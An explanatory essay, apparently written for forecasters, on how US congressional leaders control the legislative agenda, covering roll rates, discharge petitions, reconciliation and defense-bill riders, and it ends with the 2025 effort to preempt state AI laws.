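Political scientists test the theory by counting rolls. A party, whether in the majority or the minority, is rolled when a measure passes although most of the party's members opposed it. A party's roll rate is the share of votes, usually on final passage, in which this happens.

Suppose the minority median is at 20 and current laws are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without any blocking, the theory predicts that the majority would be rolled on the 44% of bills where current law is between 48 and 92, and the minority on the 48% where it is below 48. If leaders block every bill in the 48-to-92 zone, only 56 of every 100 bills get a vote. The majority's roll rate then falls to zero, while the minority's rises to 48 out of 56, or 86%.

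Real minority roll rates are much lower than that because many bills are uncontroversial, but the gap between the parties is still large. Cox and McCubbins found that since Reed's rules, the majority's roll rate on House bills has generally been a few percent at most, while the minority's has often been a quarter or more.

Some of the majority's few rolls happen because leaders allow them. Speaker Boehner allowed one on the Homeland Security bill of 2015. In April 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson held a vote on military aid to Ukraine, which passed 311–112 with 101 Republicans in favor and 112 against. Leaders make such exceptions when they think blocking the bill would hurt the party more than passing it. These exceptions are rare, so a forecaster should have specific evidence, such as a public commitment from the Speaker, before expecting one.

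### Explanations that rely less on party leaders

Keith Krehbiel, a critic of the cartel theory, argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that much of what looks like party power follows from members' own preferences and the number of votes each step requires. A pivotal voter is the legislator whose vote decides whether a proposal gets enough votes. To become law, a bill has to satisfy the middle member of each chamber, the senator who supplies the 60th vote to end a filibuster, and either the president or the member who supplies the last vote needed for a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

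On the same scale, suppose a conservative president would veto any move to the left. The deciding vote on a veto override is a member at 68, and the deciding vote on ending a filibuster against a conservative bill is a senator at 35. If current law is at 55, a move left to 48 fails because the member at 68 would uphold the veto. If current law is at 40, a move right to 48 fails because the senator at 35 would support a filibuster. Congress therefore cannot change any law between 35 and 68, no matter who sets the schedule.

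The two theories therefore make the same prediction about many failed bills and different predictions about others. If current law is at 85, the member at 68 would accept anything down to 51, so Krehbiel's theory predicts a new law at about 51. The majority median, at 70, would rather keep 85, so the cartel theory predicts that leaders will block the bill. In this example, the predictions differ whenever current law is between 68 and 92.

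Krehbiel also warned against treating votes that members would have cast anyway as evidence of party power. Canen and colleagues, discussing his work, explain that members of a party tend to think alike, so a party can look strongest when its members agree and its leaders have the least need to discipline them.

The same problem affects roll rates. If the majority median is at 54 instead of 70 and nobody blocks anything, the majority is rolled on 12% of bills and the minority is still rolled on 48%. The majority does better only because its typical member is closer to the center of the House. The cartel theory predicts a low majority roll rate, but a low rate is weak evidence for the theory until someone separates blocking from agreement.

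John Aldrich and David Rohde accept that parties matter but expect leaders' power to vary. Under their theory, conditional party government, members give their leaders more power when they agree among themselves and disagree with the other party. Leaders can then limit amendments, reward loyalty and pass bills to the right or left of what the floor median wants. When members disagree among themselves, they have less reason to trust leaders with this power, because a leader might use it against them.

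This condition can hold on one subject but not another. Republicans in 2025 largely agreed on cutting taxes but disagreed on overriding state AI laws. Under Aldrich and Rohde's theory, a forecaster would expect strong leadership on the tax bill and weak leadership on the AI provision inside it, even though the same leaders handled both.

### Tests that separate rules from preferences

State legislatures provide a better test of the cartel theory than Congress because their rules vary from chamber to chamber. In *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013), Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman recorded which state chambers let committees or majority leaders keep bills from the floor, and found that majority parties were rolled less often in those chambers. This supports the theory, although the chambers may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

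Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins reduced that problem in *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010) by studying California and Colorado, where agenda powers differed without a large simultaneous change in membership. Colorado voters approved a measure in 1988 that required committees to vote on every bill and ended the Rules Committee's power to hold bills back. In both states, majorities were rolled less often and minorities more often when leaders had stronger agenda powers. Anzia and Cohn later described the California difference as statistically insignificant, so Colorado is the stronger case.

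The effects were also modest. The minority did badly with or without the majority's agenda powers, as the student notes in Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins* point out. The notes conclude that persuasion by leaders must matter more than formal rules, but like-minded majority members would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. The results show that removing leaders' power to block would leave most outcomes unchanged. On most bills, the majority's leaders and the middle of the chamber want the same thing.

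Canen and colleagues tried to separate leaders' choice of bills from their pressure on members, using whip counts from 1977–1986, which record how members told their party they planned to vote. Members gave these answers before most of the pressure began, so the answers are better evidence of their own preferences than their votes are. The researchers estimate that party discipline accounted for 34% of the polarization in House voting in 1979–80 and 44% in 1985–86, and they attribute the rest to differences in ideology.

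They also estimate that, of every 100 issues on which the majority could act, leaders ignore 7 because the gain is too small, take 86 straight to the floor, and run a whip count on the other 7. After the count, leaders drop 2 of those 7 and bring 5 to a vote. These numbers are rough because they depend on assumptions about current laws that nobody ever proposed to change, and the drop rate of 2 in 7 is much higher than the 6% that Evans found by direct tally over a longer period.

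Changing only members' ideology in the model mostly altered which bills the leaders pursued, while removing only party discipline mostly altered whether the bills passed. Without discipline, several major measures, including debt limit increases and the 1981 tax cut, would have failed or lost a lot of support. The views of most majority-party members are therefore a good guide to whether leaders will bring up an AI bill, but its chances of passing after that depend more on how hard leaders are willing to press.

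The evidence for cartel theory is weaker on elections. According to the theory, members give up control of the schedule partly because a well-managed party wins more seats, but researchers have not found that agenda control improves the majority's election results. This weakens the theory's explanation of why members delegate, but not the evidence that leaders block bills. A member may be content with leaders who block bills she dislikes, even if that wins her no votes.

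### Why blocking is easier than passing

Majority leaders can leave a bill off the schedule without a vote, but they need a majority to pass one. Their control of procedure helps them pass a bill only if the members in the middle prefer it to current law.

The House Rules Committee can give leaders a better result than 48 by issuing a closed rule, which allows no floor amendments. Closed rules are common. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) list 115 bills and resolutions considered under them in 2023–24. If current law is at 30, the median House member, at 48, is 18 points from it, so she will accept any bill up to 66. Leaders can offer 65 and get nearly everything their own median member wants.

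If current law is at 50, however, she will accept only a bill between 46 and 50, and the majority median prefers 50 to all of those. Leaders then have no bill to offer that both members would support. They can try pressure, but it mainly moves members who were already almost indifferent. The best they can do for the party is to leave the law unchanged.

Clarke, Monroe and Jenkins (2017), in *From Rolls to Disappointments*, call a vote a disappointment when most of the majority party supports a measure but the House defeats it. A disappointment is a failure of positive agenda control, the power to bring a proposal to a vote and get it passed, whereas a roll is a failure of negative agenda control, the power to keep a proposal from a vote.

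They found that disappointments have been nearly as common as rolls in the modern House, and both are rare. Many of the disappointments involved major subjects, including the debt limit, appropriations, foreign aid and energy. But the count of disappointments misses most of leaders' failures to pass something, because leaders seldom take a bill to the floor without expecting to win. For example, the Republican health care bill that leaders withdrew in March 2017 was neither a roll nor a disappointment. A low number of rolls reflects successful blocking, but there may be few disappointments only because leaders gave up before the vote.

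A leader's opposition is therefore stronger evidence than a leader's support. If the Speaker opposes a stand-alone AI bill, it will very probably die without a vote, even if its sponsors claim to have the votes. If he supports one that divides his party, the forecaster still has to count votes, because the Speaker may abandon the bill or weaken it substantially. His support is much stronger evidence for a bill that most of his members like than for one that a quarter of them strongly oppose.

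Leaders' silence on a bill is usually evidence against its passage too, except for small bills that can pass with little floor time and provisions that can become riders on larger bills.

### When members defeat a special rule

A majority in the House can overrule its leaders by defeating a special rule or by completing a discharge petition. Both were rare until recently.

| Congress | Special rules the House defeated | Discharge petitions that reached 218 signatures |
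|---|---|---|
| 118th (2023–24) | 7 | 2 |
| 119th (from January 2025) | 5 by June 30, 2026 | At least 10 by November 11, 2026 |

Before 2023, the House had last defeated a rule in 2002. John Boehner, Paul Ryan and Nancy Pelosi never lost such a vote as Speaker, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could the US House Find a Path to a Bipartisan Budget Deal?*. Speaker Kevin McCarthy lost three in 2023, and Johnson, who replaced him that October, lost four before the end of 2024. The Washington Examiner's *House fails to extend ban on Trump tariff repeal votes* reports that a defeat in February 2026 was the seventh of Johnson's speakership. The fifth defeat of the current Congress came on June 30, according to *House Conservatives Block Procedural Rule Once Again* (Goddard, 2026).

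The members who defeat a rule often don't object to the bills it would bring up. The rule that failed in April 2025, by 206 to 222, covered bills on judges and elections, but it also contained language to block a discharge petition. That petition, led by Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, would have let House members with newborn children vote by proxy. The Republicans who joined Democrats against the rule did so to protect the petition.

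In February 2026, House leaders brought up a rule that would have extended a ban on votes to end President Trump's tariffs. They postponed the vote for hours while they pressed members to support it, then lost 214–217 when Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley voted with every Democrat. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that the leaders expected to lose by the time the vote was held, and that the Rules Committee met again that evening to write a revised rule.

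The dispute that began in June 2026 shows how few compromises some holdouts will accept. Trump wanted Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to show identification. Johnson proposed a rule that would attach it to the annual defense bill after the House had passed the defense bill. According to NOTUS's *Johnson's Defense Bill Gamble Collapses*, Luna called this a "procedural head fake" because the Senate could separate the two. She said she would support the rule only if she could put the voter ID requirements in the text of the defense bill. Thirteen Republicans voted with Democrats and defeated the rule 198–224, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House GOP defections block move to attach Trump-backed elections measure* (2026) reports. Johnson sent the House home early for its July 4 recess.

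Two weeks later the House adopted a different rule, 215–211. The rule would join the voter ID bill to a spending bill after the House passed the spending bill. This was almost the same procedure Luna had rejected, but she said she would let the House try it. Leaders also promised other holdouts a committee markup on border security. According to Roll Call's *Johnson appeases holdouts and unfreezes House floor* (2026), nothing in the rule obliged the Senate to take up the voter ID bill.

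Leaders usually recover from these defeats quickly. In July 2025 the House rejected a rule for three cryptocurrency bills and a defense spending bill, 196–223. It adopted a rule for them the next day, and one of the cryptocurrency bills, the GENIUS Act, became law that week. Axios' *Johnson puts down GOP revolt that left House agenda in limbo* (2026) describes how leaders avoided a defeat in April 2026 by spending two hours finding votes while the roll call was open.

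When the House defeats a rule for a bill, forecasters should lower the odds that the bill passes by a particular date much more than the odds that it eventually passes. The defeat endangers an AI provision in the bill mainly when the holdouts want that provision removed. If they want something unrelated, the provision may survive unchanged, and leaders could even add an AI provision as part of the deal.

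### When members use a discharge petition

Discharge petitions have succeeded far more often in this Congress than before. In the 118th Congress, members filed 20 and two succeeded, according to Don Wolfensberger, a former House Rules Committee staff director. In the current Congress, eight of the first 23 succeeded, or 35%.

The eighth discharge petition reached 218 signatures in May 2026. That month, Axios calculated in *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) that the ten successful petitions since 2024 made up more than a fifth of all successful ones since 1935. In September, a petition succeeded for the Major Richard Star Act, which would let more combat-injured veterans collect both military retirement pay and disability benefits. The petition on the second Epstein bill followed in November.

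A discharge petition's chances depend largely on the size of the majority. If every minority member signs, the petition needs only enough majority signatures to reach 218. That was four Republicans in November 2026, when Democrats held 214 seats. It was 24 at the start of Trump's first term in 2017, according to No Labels' *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House*. A forecaster can therefore judge much of the outlook for petitions from the seat count alone on the first day of a new Congress.

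It also matters who the remaining signers are. Leaders can punish a member who signs, but they have little hold over one who is leaving. J News Network's *Epstein files petition reaches 218 signatures* (2026) reports that all four Republicans who signed the second Epstein petition will leave the House in January. Bacon, who is retiring, signed four of the six petitions whose measures had passed the House by June. Members in competitive districts sign too. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania signed three of the six and told the Washington Examiner that he would support good legislation for his district "whether it's a discharge or not".

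Leaders sometimes provoke discharge petitions by refusing to allow a vote on an amendment. In late 2025, Republican leaders blocked amendments from their own members, including Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, that would have extended the larger tax credits for health insurance. Fitzpatrick had proposed a two-year extension, but he and three other Republicans then signed a Democratic petition for a three-year one, and the House passed it. The same could happen with an AI bill that leaders block, if a few majority members care enough to sign a petition.

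Signing a discharge petition is harder for members than voting for the bill. Seven Republicans signed the petition for a bill to speed up the negotiation of first union contracts, and 28 voted for the bill. The gap was much wider on the first Epstein bill, which Johnson had urged Republicans not to help force to the floor. Once the petition had succeeded, the House passed the bill 427–1. If a petition is close to 218 signatures, the forecaster should focus on whether it will get the last ones, because the vote afterwards is usually easier to win.

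The House clerk publishes the names of a discharge petition's signers and updates them daily, and members can withdraw their signatures until the petition reaches 218 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The last few signatures may take a long time or never come. In early September 2026, a petition for the American Dream and Promise Act, an immigration bill, had 217 signatures, including those of every Democrat, and needed one more Republican, according to *Dream Act Petition One Signature Away From Forcing a House Vote* (Manríquez, 2026).

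Leaders can also respond to a discharge petition. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reports that after Democrats began the petition for the Star Act, Republicans introduced a competing bill that would pay for the benefits by cutting other benefits. Leaders can also offer a signer a different concession, or use a rule to disable the petition, as they tried to do with Luna's in April 2025. That attempt failed on the floor, but Johnson still stopped her proposal afterwards.

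Most of these bills then stall in the Senate. By mid-June 2026, six of the eight measures had passed the House and only the first Epstein bill had become law, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026). That is one law from 23 petitions, or about 4%, with some bills still pending. Both bills that succeeded by petition in 2024 became law, but they gave tax relief to disaster victims and larger Social Security benefits to some retirees, and few senators wanted to oppose those. An AI safety bill with strong industry opposition would probably do worse. A forecaster can therefore give a bill with 215 signatures very different probabilities of getting a House vote and of becoming law.

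### What a Senate majority leader can't do

The Senate majority leader can also keep most bills from getting a vote. Most House bills that succeeded by discharge petition died this way, since no petition can force them onto the Senate floor. Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins, in *Negative Agenda Control in the Senate and House* (2007), compared roll rates and found that the majority parties in the two chambers had broadly similar power to block bills, although the Senate gives its leader much less formal authority.

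By custom, the presiding officer recognizes the majority leader before any other senator who wants to speak, so the leader can be first to propose taking up a bill and first to offer amendments once the Senate is considering it. But the Senate has no committee that decides which amendments members may offer.

The leader's main defense against unwanted amendments is to "fill the amendment tree." The Senate allows only a certain number of amendments to be pending at once, so the leader uses his right to speak first to offer enough of his own to fill every place. Senators who wanted a vote on their proposals can respond by refusing to end debate, and 41 of them can block the bill. A leader who needs votes from the other party therefore often has to allow some of its amendments.

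Some laws also let a few senators force a vote that the leader doesn't want. The National Emergencies Act, for example, lets them force a vote on ending an emergency that the president has declared. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, used it in April 2025 to challenge Trump's tariffs on Canada, and the Senate passed his resolution 51–48 although Majority Leader Thune opposed it. House leaders avoided a similar vote for months by using special rules to switch off the procedure, until the House voted down such a rule in February 2026.

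Where no such law applies, a senator can try to offer an amendment to almost any bill that reaches the floor. The leader can best prevent this by keeping the bill off the floor, but he can't do that indefinitely with a bill his own party needs to pass.

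## Must-pass bills and amendments that remove a single provision

Leaders can keep most bills off the floor, but they have to bring up the ones their own party needs, such as the annual defense bill or a large tax bill. Sponsors of an AI provision therefore try to get it into one of those bills, and opponents try to force a vote on the provision alone.

Suppose that 53 majority-party senators want a tax bill and 47 minority senators oppose it. The bill contains an AI provision that all 47 dislike. So do 40 of the 53, though they care much more about the tax cuts. If senators vote only on the whole bill, it passes 53–47 with the AI provision included. If one senator can first offer an amendment to strike the provision, the Senate removes it 87–13 and then passes the bill 53–47. The senators hold the same opinions in both cases, so a forecaster who counted public statements would find 87 opponents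 of the provision either way.

A separate vote also makes members who want to keep the AI provision defend it on its own merits, whereas a member who votes for the whole bill can point to the tax cuts. Members with no strong view tend to join the popular side, and the provision's supporters may give up once they can see they will lose. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to ban state AI laws, voted to strike the ban in the 99–1 vote. Such a margin overstates how many senators would have risked the bill to remove the provision.

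Opponents of a provision can also lose a separate vote on it. In 2003 House Republican leaders had no Democratic support for a bill to change Head Start, the preschool program for poor children. They let Democrats offer two amendments against its most disputed parts, which exempted religious groups from anti-discrimination rules and gave eight states block grants. The amendments failed 199–231 and 200–229, with four Republicans voting for each. The bill then passed 217–216, with 12 Republicans against. Leaders usually count votes before allowing a separate vote, so their permission is some evidence that the provision will survive.

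### How House leaders grant or deny a separate vote

Besides a closed rule, the Rules Committee can write an open rule, which lets members offer any amendment that fits the bill's subject and the House's other rules, or a structured rule, which allows only the amendments the committee picks from those members submit in advance. A member can therefore file an amendment to strike a provision, announce it to her voters and never get a vote on it.

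House leaders once allowed more amendments to spending bills. *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House of Representatives* (McKissick 2024) reports that about 30% of appropriations bills came to the floor under a restrictive rule from the 60th Congress, which began in 1907, through the 111th, which ended in January 2011. The share was about 90% from the 112th Congress through the 115th, which ended in January 2019.

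Leaders can do this only because majority-party members vote for the rules. Strand and Lang quote the Rules Committee's own statement that it can do almost anything a House majority will vote for. Before adopting a rule, the House votes on the "previous question", a motion to end debate on the rule. If that motion fails, the minority can propose amendments to the rule, including one that would allow a vote to strike the provision. Majority-party members almost never let the motion fail. A member who demands a separate vote on an AI provision and then votes for both the previous question and the rule has given up her best chance of getting one.

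The member in charge of a bill, usually the committee chair, can offer a manager's amendment, a package of changes to many parts of the bill. McKissick found that these packages change policy more often than not, despite their reputation for fixing typing errors and cross-references. Some contain proposals that the Rules Committee had refused to allow as separate amendments. On the spending bills of 2009–10, the members whose proposals went into these packages were further from the middle of the majority party than those whose amendments reached the floor. McKissick's explanation is that leaders include members' proposals in exchange for votes for restrictive rules, though the evidence for this is inconsistent.

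An objector can therefore get a provision softened or removed without any vote on it. A provision can also pass despite opposition to it, because members who dislike one item in a manager's amendment have to accept or reject the whole package.

A self-executing rule changes a bill's text when the House adopts the rule, so members don't get a separate vote even on the package of changes. On the evening of May 21, 2025, House leaders released a manager's amendment to the budget bill that, among many other changes, raised the bill's cap on deductions for state and local taxes from $30,000 to $40,000. The House adopted the rule overnight and passed the bill, 215–214, the next morning. Forecasters predicting whether a provision will be in a House-passed bill should check the Rules Committee's website until the rule is adopted.

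House leaders can also write a rule that creates separate votes on parts of a package. In April 2024 Speaker Johnson had the House vote separately on aid to Ukraine, aid to Israel, aid to Taiwan and its neighbors, and a fourth bill that included the forced sale of TikTok. A different majority passed each one. The rule combined all four into a single bill, which the Senate passed without voting separately on each part.

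Until 2021, the minority party in the House could offer one amendment that leaders had little power to block. Just before final passage, it could make a motion to recommit the bill (return it to committee) with instructions to change the text immediately. If the motion passed, the House took up the change within minutes. In February 2019, 26 Democrats joined Republicans to amend a gun bill this way, requiring officials to notify immigration authorities when an unauthorized immigrant tries to buy a gun.

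The House's Democratic majority abolished instructions in motions to recommit in 2021, and Republicans did not restore them when they took over in 2023. The motion now only sends a bill back to committee. A minority member can announce an amendment for the committee to adopt, but majority members can dismiss the vote as procedural. A forecaster should give the motion little weight as a way to remove an AI provision.

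The minority has some influence over amendments when majority leaders are short of votes. Between 1955 and 2002, 1,630 House bills had at least one recorded vote on an amendment. On 426 of them (26%), at least one amendment passed even though most majority-party members voted against it. With other differences between bills held constant, the probability of this was about 40% if leaders had taken a whip count on the bill and 23% if they hadn't.

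One explanation is that leaders who need a few minority votes let the minority offer amendments in exchange. But leaders also take whip counts on bills that divide their own party, and a divided party would lose more amendment votes even without such a bargain. The figures also come from a House that voted on amendments more freely than today's. They suggest only that a separate vote on a disputed AI provision becomes more likely when leaders need votes from the other party to pass a bill.

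### How a provision survives reconciliation

House leaders can prevent a separate vote on a single provision. Senate leaders can't do so during reconciliation, when a senator can raise a Byrd rule objection to a provision or offer an amendment to strike it.

Republican and Democratic staff argue over the draft reconciliation bill line by line before the Senate parliamentarian, in private meetings known as the "Byrd bath". The presiding officer nearly always follows her advice. She seldom publishes her reasons, and news of her advice mostly comes from senators' offices. In 2025, Democrats on the Budget Committee published lists of the provisions that had failed her review.

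The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) counts 83 formal Byrd rule objections on the floor from 1985 to August 2022, of which 73 succeeded in whole or in part. All 48 objections to amendments that senators wanted to offer succeeded, as did 25 of the 35 objections (71%) to text already in a bill, an amendment or a House–Senate agreement. These figures leave out provisions that drafters removed after the private review, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often a doubtful provision survives the whole process.

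The most common objection by far was that the provision had no effect on spending or revenue, which was the only ground in 40 cases. In 16 cases, senators objected that the provision fell outside the submitting committee's jurisdiction.

A provision can fail even with majority support. Senators moved to waive the Byrd rule 69 times, and 60 of those motions failed, including 23 that at least 51 senators supported. Eight of the nine successful waivers protected text that was already in the committee's bill or the House–Senate agreement.

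A law that only forbade states to regulate AI would neither spend nor raise money, so it would fail the first Byrd test. But a provision passes that test if it changes "the terms and conditions under which outlays are made". A sponsor can therefore offer states federal money on the condition that they stop enforcing their AI laws. Including some new money helps make the budget effect more than "merely incidental". The money has to come from a program that the submitting committee oversees. Senate Budget Committee officials determine the budget figures that the parliamentarian uses.

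A provision with a large budget effect may still break the Byrd rule. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that the increase broke the rule. Democrats considered replacing it with a tax penalty on large companies that paid low wages, but dropped the idea within days. Bernie Sanders then tried to add the increase on the floor and lost 42–58, short of the 60 votes he needed.

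Redrafting preemption as a funding condition also weakens it. A state that values its AI law more than the money can refuse the money, and a sponsor who offers more to prevent this gives opponents another reason to object. A funding condition may not count as preemption under the wording of a question such as "Will Congress preempt state AI laws?", so forecasters should read the redrafted text before answering.

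A provision that passes the Byrd review can still be removed by amendment during the vote-a-rama, a long series of votes on amendments. Senators usually agree to give each side about a minute to speak before each vote, and the session ends when they are too tired to continue. In 2025 it lasted more than 24 hours.

| What a senator wants to do | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Strike a provision | Majority |
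| Make a change on the same subject that does not add to the deficit | Majority |
| Add something on another subject, or something that costs money without paying for it | 60, if any senator objects |
| Keep a provision that the presiding officer has ruled against under the Byrd rule | 60 |
| Pass the bill | Majority |

A majority is 51 votes if all 100 senators vote. A strike amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it.

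The Congressional Budget Act bars many amendments that would undo a bill's required savings without replacing them, but it exempts motions to strike a provision. It is therefore easier for a senator to remove an AI provision than to add one.

An adopted amendment can still be undone. In March 2021 the Senate adopted a Republican amendment on unemployment benefits by 50–49, then replaced it with a Democratic one later the same night. Leaders can also undo a strike amendment with a final substitute for the whole bill, if they can find a majority for the substitute, but they have little reason to try after a lopsided vote.

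The House could put the provision back, but the Senate would then have to vote on the bill again, and any senator could raise the Byrd rule against the restored text. Even a small change takes time, as in 2017, when senators removed three provisions from the tax bill, including its title, and the House had to vote again.

### How the defense bill picks up riders and loses them

Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961. That makes the bill a dependable way to pass a rider, but the rider has to get through several stages, and it is usually most at risk at the stage with the least public information.

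The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a version of the annual defense authorization bill, usually between May and July. The House committee debates its version in public, while the Senate committee does most of its work behind closed doors. A rider about AI in weapons belongs to these committees, but a rider about AI companies or chip exports usually also falls under another committee's jurisdiction. In the House, that committee could delay the bill by asking to review it, so the two chairs normally exchange letters in which the other chair waives the review but keeps the committee's claim to the subject. If the other chair refuses, the Armed Services chair has a strong reason to leave the rider out.

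House members often submit more than a thousand amendments to the defense bill. The Rules Committee allows a few hundred to reach the floor, and leaders group many of them into packages that pass together, often by voice vote. The House's adoption of an AI rider in such a package doesn't show that a majority supports the rider itself.

In the Senate, the bill's managers collect amendments that nobody opposes into a managers' package. They usually need unanimous consent to adopt it, so one senator can keep a rider out of the package without a recorded vote. In some years, including 2021, 2022 and 2024, the Senate did not pass its own version before the final bill was ready, and most senators' amendments got no vote.

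The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees lead the talks on the final text of the annual defense bill, usually without a formal conference. They send riders on other subjects to the "four corners": the chair and senior minority member of the House committee responsible for the subject, and their Senate counterparts. A rider generally needs the consent of all four. Party leaders can overrule them, but doing so risks losing votes for the bill.

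Negotiators usually drop controversial riders when they reconcile the House and Senate bills, and they can do so without naming who objected or holding a separate vote. In 2021 the House passed a defense bill that would have required women to register for the draft. Negotiators dropped the requirement even though the Senate committee's version also included it. They also left out a rule requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but Congress enacted a version of it in a spending bill three months later.

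Leaders can also add riders that neither chamber has passed. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the defense bill, days before lawmakers expected to finish it. According to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill" and said, "we will block it." Negotiators left the ban out of the bill. A threat from a member of the committee that handles the subject deserves more weight than the same threat from another senator, because negotiators are more likely to need that committee's consent.

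Rider sponsors also have to offset new mandatory spending, which continues without an annual appropriation. Negotiators try to keep total mandatory spending from rising, so they often refuse a rider that increases it. AI rules for companies usually cost the government little, which removes one common reason to drop them.

House leaders bring the finished bill to a final vote under suspension of the rules or under a rule that allows no amendments. In the Senate, opponents can delay the bill and may get votes on a few amendments in return for letting it proceed faster, but leaders usually require 60 votes for those amendments to pass. In December 2022, Joe Manchin got such a vote on his proposal to speed up permits for energy projects, which negotiators had left out of the bill, and it failed 47–47. A rider that appears in the published final text will almost certainly become law if the bill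 does.

The House's adoption of a controversial rider in the summer is weaker evidence that it will become law than an agreement among the four corners in November. Chip export controls are the clearest recent AI example, because sponsors have repeatedly tried to attach them to the defense bill. Before the final text is released, a forecaster should check whether both chambers' versions contain the rider, whether any of the four corners has objected, and whether the White House opposes it.

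### How much law passes inside other bills

Riders account for a large share of new law. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied "hitchhikers", their term for bills that became law as parts of other bills. They searched each Congress's laws for text from bills that had failed in the same Congress, much as plagiarism software does. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, their own summary of the research, reports that about half of all the bills that became law over two decades were hitchhikers. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

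If the 118th Congress enacted as many bills inside other bills as it did on their own, its rate of 1.7% would rise to about 3.3%. This estimate is rough because the share comes from earlier decades, and it excludes bills that were only partly enacted or whose text became law in a later Congress. Without other information about an AI bill, a reasonable starting estimate is closer to 3% than 2% if the question counts enactment inside another bill, and near 2% if it counts only enactment under the bill's own number.

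Hitchhikers are also less partisan than other laws. Counting them doubles the number of members with at least one success, and more of those members belong to the minority party or hold no leadership post. Casas Salleras and colleagues suggest that leaders probably judge these proposals more on their merits because few people notice them. An AI provision that becomes famous loses this advantage. Half of enacted bills may be hitchhikers, but a rider that forty state attorneys general have denounced has a much lower chance of enactment than a typical hitchhiker.

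Sometimes a provision's sponsor votes against the bill that enacts it. The Affordable Care Act began as H.R. 3590, a seven-page bill on mortgage assistance for members of the military, and became a health care law of about 900 pages. The law contained many provisions that Republicans had first proposed, such as one on disclosing information about nursing homes, but no Republican voted for it. A vote against a large bill is poor evidence that the legislator opposes any particular part of it.

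Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, tracked how text from House members' bills ended up in other members' bills from 1989 to early 2015. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, sponsored 41 bills in 2007–08, and none became law. But text from her bills got into other members' bills three times, and two of those became law, as did five of her amendments. It is therefore worth searching a must-pass bill for a proposal's wording as well as its title.

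### Amendments meant to kill a bill

Opponents sometimes add a provision to a bill to try to make the bill fail. Political scientists call the provision a killer amendment if the bill would have passed without it but fails with it. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, explains why killer amendments are possible but rare.

The most famous example is the Powell amendment of 1956. The House was considering federal money for building schools, and Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a New York Democrat, proposed denying it to states that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation. In a simplified account, the House had three groups, and any two of them made a majority.

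| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Northern supporters of school aid | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Opponents of school aid | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The original bill would have passed, because southern Democrats and northern supporters both preferred it to no bill. But the northern supporters and the opponents of aid voted together to add Powell's amendment. Southern Democrats then joined the opponents of aid to defeat the amended bill.

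The northern supporters ended up with their last choice. They could have avoided this by voting against the amendment, but they would have had to explain a vote against desegregation to their constituents. Scholars disagreed for years about whether southern Democrats would have supported the original bill. Evans and others later found whip counts in which enough of them said yes or leaned yes to pass it easily.

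Most killer amendments fail because the bill's supporters recognize the tactic and vote the amendment down. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that a killer amendment works when it raises an issue that voters care about and easily understand, and that divides the majority party. Members then find it too politically risky to vote strategically against the amendment to save the bill. All five historical cases that earlier scholars had identified involved race.

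Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on final passage, and had added amendments by recorded vote to only 26 of them. Statistical tests of how the coalitions changed between votes ruled out 18 of the 26. After a closer look at the rest, they found five amendments that likely killed their bills, including Powell's. Those five bills were about 4% of the defeated measures. Members or others described 76 amendments as killers in the two Congresses from 1993 to 1996, and none of them can be blamed for a bill's defeat.

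When a senator calls an AI rider in a must-pass bill a poison pill, or threatens to vote no because of it, the rider is more likely to be removed than the bill is to fail.

Bills that Congress does not have to pass are more vulnerable to amendments, and counts of defeated bills leave out some of the bills that amendments stop. In 2007 House Democratic leaders halted debate on a bill to give Washington, D.C., a full vote in the House because Republicans had moved to recommit it with language repealing the city's gun restrictions. The House passed the bill a month later under a procedure that kept the gun language out. In 2009 the Senate added a similar gun provision, 62–36, and passed the voting-rights bill 61–37. House leaders never found a way to pass the bill without a vote on guns, and it died without losing a vote on final passage in either chamber.

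## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025–2026

Republican leaders spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. After both attempts failed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026 members of both parties drafted bills to replace some of those laws with federal rules. Every version met loud opposition, so that alone can't explain why one passed the House and another was never included in a bill.

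### A ban that few House members had noticed

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into its part of the budget bill. The ban would have covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, such as rules that treat AI like any other technology. The Markup cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016. In California alone, the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals.

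The committee approved its text 30–24 on May 14, and two days later 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. They had no votes in the House, and Democrats, who also objected, were already going to vote against the bill. House Republicans, whose votes would decide the matter, hardly criticized the ban in public.

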